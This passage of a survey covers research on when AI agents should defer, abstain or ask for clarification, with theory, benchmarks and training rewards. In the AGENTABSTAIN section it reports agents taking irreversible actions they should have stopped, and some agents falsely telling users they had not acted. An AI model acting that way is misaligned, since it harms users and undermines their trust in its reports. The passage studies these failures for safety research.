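Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has nobody to ask but can fall back on a safe action worth 0, such as doing nothing. They assume that the value of acting normally can't fall suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose acting normally is worth 1 in a familiar situation and can fall by at most 0.5 for each unit of distance from it. Acting normally is then no worse than the safe action up to a distance of 2, and at a distance of 3 it can lose at most 0.5. The agent can therefore try acting in somewhat unfamiliar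 situations, learn from the results, and take the safe action in very unfamiliar ones. Their proof that regret grows more slowly than time also requires each situation to be an independent draw from the same distribution, which real situations seldom are.

### An imitator that hands back control

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, start from the disagreement between hypotheses instead of the distance between states. Their agent imitates a demonstrator and asks the demonstrator to take over when the likely explanations of past behaviour disagree about what to do:

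1. It keeps a probability for each policy the demonstrator might be following, and updates these whenever the demonstrator acts.
2. It takes a policy seriously if the policy's probability is at least α times the combined probability of all policies at least as likely, itself included.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these policies gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask.

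So the probability of asking is

P(ask) = 1 − Σ (lowest probability of action *a* among the policies taken seriously)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The courier's agent shows how this works. After fifty trips at home, "values speed" and "values scenery" are still equally likely.

| | Takes the river road | Takes the estate road | Asks the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home town | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
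| Second town | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The agent never asks at home, where the two policies agree, but in the second town it asks about three times in four. Each answer shifts the odds between the policies by a factor of a little over seven. The agent stops considering the losing policy after three answers that agree when α is 0.01, and after five when α is 0.0001.

The lowest probability is a safe choice because, as long as the demonstrator's real policy is among those taken seriously, the agent is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action on its own initiative. At each step, counting the times when it asks and the demonstrator acts, the overall probability of an action is at most (1 + P(ask)) times what it would have been with the demonstrator in charge. It follows that over the agent's lifetime

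probability of a disaster ≤ exp(Q) × its probability with the demonstrator in charge

where Q is the most that the probabilities of asking can add up to. If Q is 5, a disaster that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of one in a million has a probability of at most about one in 6,700.

The agent could also wrongly discard the demonstrator's real policy. If the agent initially assigns that policy probability w, the chance of ever discarding it is at most α/w, which is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' advice to set α a few orders of magnitude below w. But someone has to estimate w, and the bound does not hold if the real policy was never on the agent's list of candidates. It is also unclear how engineers could keep such a list for a large neural network.

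### Language models that see the ambiguity and answer anyway

Unlike the coin agent, language models often represent their doubt. Plaut describes tests of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. Those trained for chat were badly calibrated, meaning that the probability they gave an answer didn't match how often such answers were right. Their probabilities were still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this difference was clearer in more capable models.

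Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask for clarification. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when given the same questions to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them. The models asked even less often when they were also given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

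Models identify ambiguous questions more often than they ask about them, but the gap is smaller than it looks because several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels most questions ambiguous will identify most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, but they didn't test this explanation.

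Their models were also old by 2026; the newest was GPT-4.1. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Without instructions about ambiguity, both usually answered straight away, and on general-knowledge questions they made an average of 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively.

### When an agent should not act

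An agent with access to someone's email or bank account can do something irreversible if it guesses wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, such as a missing date, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent should go ahead in one version and refuse or ask in the other. It succeeds on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

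The study tested 17 models, including the leading ones of spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding on 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at stopping than at acting. Models that were good at completing tasks were not generally better at knowing when to stop.

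Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a tool they needed (67% of pairs) and worst at noticing conflicting evidence (28%). They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. In several cases they cancelled a flight before finding that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

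When the problem appeared partway through a task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Better detection would not have helped in those cases unless the agent also acted on what it detected. In 2.6% of all runs where it should have stopped, the agent took the harmful action and then told the user it had not. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure because the user has no reason to check.

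A few lines of instruction can make agents safer. Plaut and colleagues told 12 models to quit a task if, for example, they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The researchers haven't yet checked how much of the improvement came from the option to quit and how much from the reminder to be careful.

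### When in a long task a question still helps

The timing of a question matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 agent tasks and supplied it at a chosen point in the work. The missing information was either the goal (what the user wanted produced) or an input (which data to use). The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

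| When the information arrived | Goal, short tool tasks | Input, short tool tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, in full instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the short tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal late was hardly better than never learning it, and very late information about inputs may even have done harm. But in code repair (the last column), learning the goal near the end still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a task is therefore too general. The groups were small (18 combinations of task and model in the first column), so differences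 of a few points mean little.

They also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which the agents could question a simulated user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's 50%. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often did not guarantee success. These rates describe one set of simulated tasks, and agents working for real customers may behave differently.

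### Training models to ask

The obvious remedy is to tell a model to ask. Dutta and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, using a simulated user who revealed a preference only if the model asked about it or got it wrong. They also tried a longer prompt that they had refined by studying where earlier conversations went wrong. On general-knowledge questions, the averages per conversation were:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Turns | Correct in the end |
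|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 63.5% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 59.8% |
| Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 64.7% |

The simple instruction prevented most wrong assumptions, but the model kept asking about points the user had already settled. The refined prompt avoided this by making the model ask far fewer questions, so the model still made most of the wrong assumptions.

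Another approach is to reward a model for questions whose answers are informative. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score each question by how much the answer raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal:

reward = log P(true goal after the answer) − log P(true goal before the question)

They divide both terms by the length of the goal's description. For the courier's agent, asking which road to take in the second town would usually raise the probability of the true preference from 0.5 to 0.88, giving a reward of log(0.88/0.5), or 0.57. Asking about the home town or staying silent would give a reward of zero. A question that lowers the probability of the true preference gives a negative reward.

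They trained a small model this way to ask questions on behalf of other agents in simulated customer service. Across five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with an average of 1.2 questions per task. When a larger model without this training asked the questions, it averaged 2.6 per task and the success rate was slightly lower than with no questions. They could also test one agent with the user's full intentions given from the start. It succeeded in 18% of tasks that way, compared with 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with them, so nearly all of its remaining failures had a cause other than missing information.

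This reward doesn't directly teach a model which requests call for a question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) added a second reward that does. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. They tested the two rewards together on questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's tax losses that doesn't say which year.

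| Rewards in training | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Also for informative questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Also for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

A model trained with the full method learned to ask which year the user meant, while an untrained model asked for "more context" and got nothing useful. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In a thousand requests, the trained model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About six in ten of its questions would therefore be unnecessary.

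The model's skill at asking for clarification may also be limited to financial tables. On NQ Open, a collection of real search queries, the trained model asked for clarification on only 9.4%. Su and Cardie cite earlier research that found more than half of the queries in the collection NQ Open was drawn from are ambiguous, so the model probably missed most of the cases where it should have asked. Li and colleagues instead interpret the low rate as a sign of restraint.

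### "What's 6?"

Asking is a learned behaviour, and like any other it can generalise badly. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the value of each unknown. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, all with exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer after the user replied.

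The prompt told Gopher to give the value once it knew all the variables. But in every example, it asked something before answering, so the examples fitted two rules equally well, "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least once". One example without unknowns would have distinguished the rules.

Training methods that reward questions can create the same ambiguity. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, take complete questions, remove details that affect the answer, and train a model to ask for them. The model loses 2 points for answering too early, loses 0.8 for a question that doesn't address anything missing, and gains up to 1 for a question that does. A model trained only on requests with something missing could learn to open every conversation with a question. Zhao and colleagues check how often their models ask unnecessary questions once they have all the information.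 Li and colleagues penalise questions about clear requests, which guards against the problem more directly but requires someone to label which requests are clear.

### People's time and mistaken answers

A question is worth more the longer its answer stays useful. In the second town, the courier's agent starts with an expected regret of 1 per trip. If it asks once which road the courier would take and follows the answer from then on, it will be wrong 12% of the time and its expected regret will fall to 0.24 per trip. Asking saves 0.76 per trip for as long as the courier's preferences last, so the question could be worth a lot of the courier's time at the start of that period but very little near the end.

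One supervisor may also have to serve many agents. Plaut argues that this would be practical if agents asked only when necessary, but that people will often not answer in time. An agent therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. He also expects commercial pressure to deploy agents with less supervision than they need. A supervisor who gets too many needless questions may also stop reading them carefully.

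The theory offers little protection against wrong answers. Plaut and colleagues compare their agent with its mentor, and Cohen and colleagues compare theirs with its demonstrator, so an agent can meet either standard while repeating all of that person's mistakes. If the sphere agent had asked the anti-expert for directions, it would have lost just as many points. The training methods have a similar gap because their simulated users know the true goal and answer accurately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested noisy answers or real people.

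Zhao and colleagues address part of this with 400 test conversations in which the user confidently states something false, such as an incorrect step in a calculation. The model has to identify and correct the error before it answers. It can do this for mistakes about mathematics or medicine by checking them against information from its training. Correcting a person who is mistaken about what they want is much harder.

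Asking the same question again helps if the person's mistakes are random, but not if they are systematic. Someone who answers correctly four times in five will give the right answer at least twice in three tries with a probability of about 0.9. But suppose a dieter says "yes" to cake nine times out of ten when asked at the canteen counter, and "no" just as often when asked a week ahead. A shopping agent that keeps asking at the counter will become more confident that it should buy the cake. Even if it also asks a week ahead, it can't tell from the answers alone which of them to believe.
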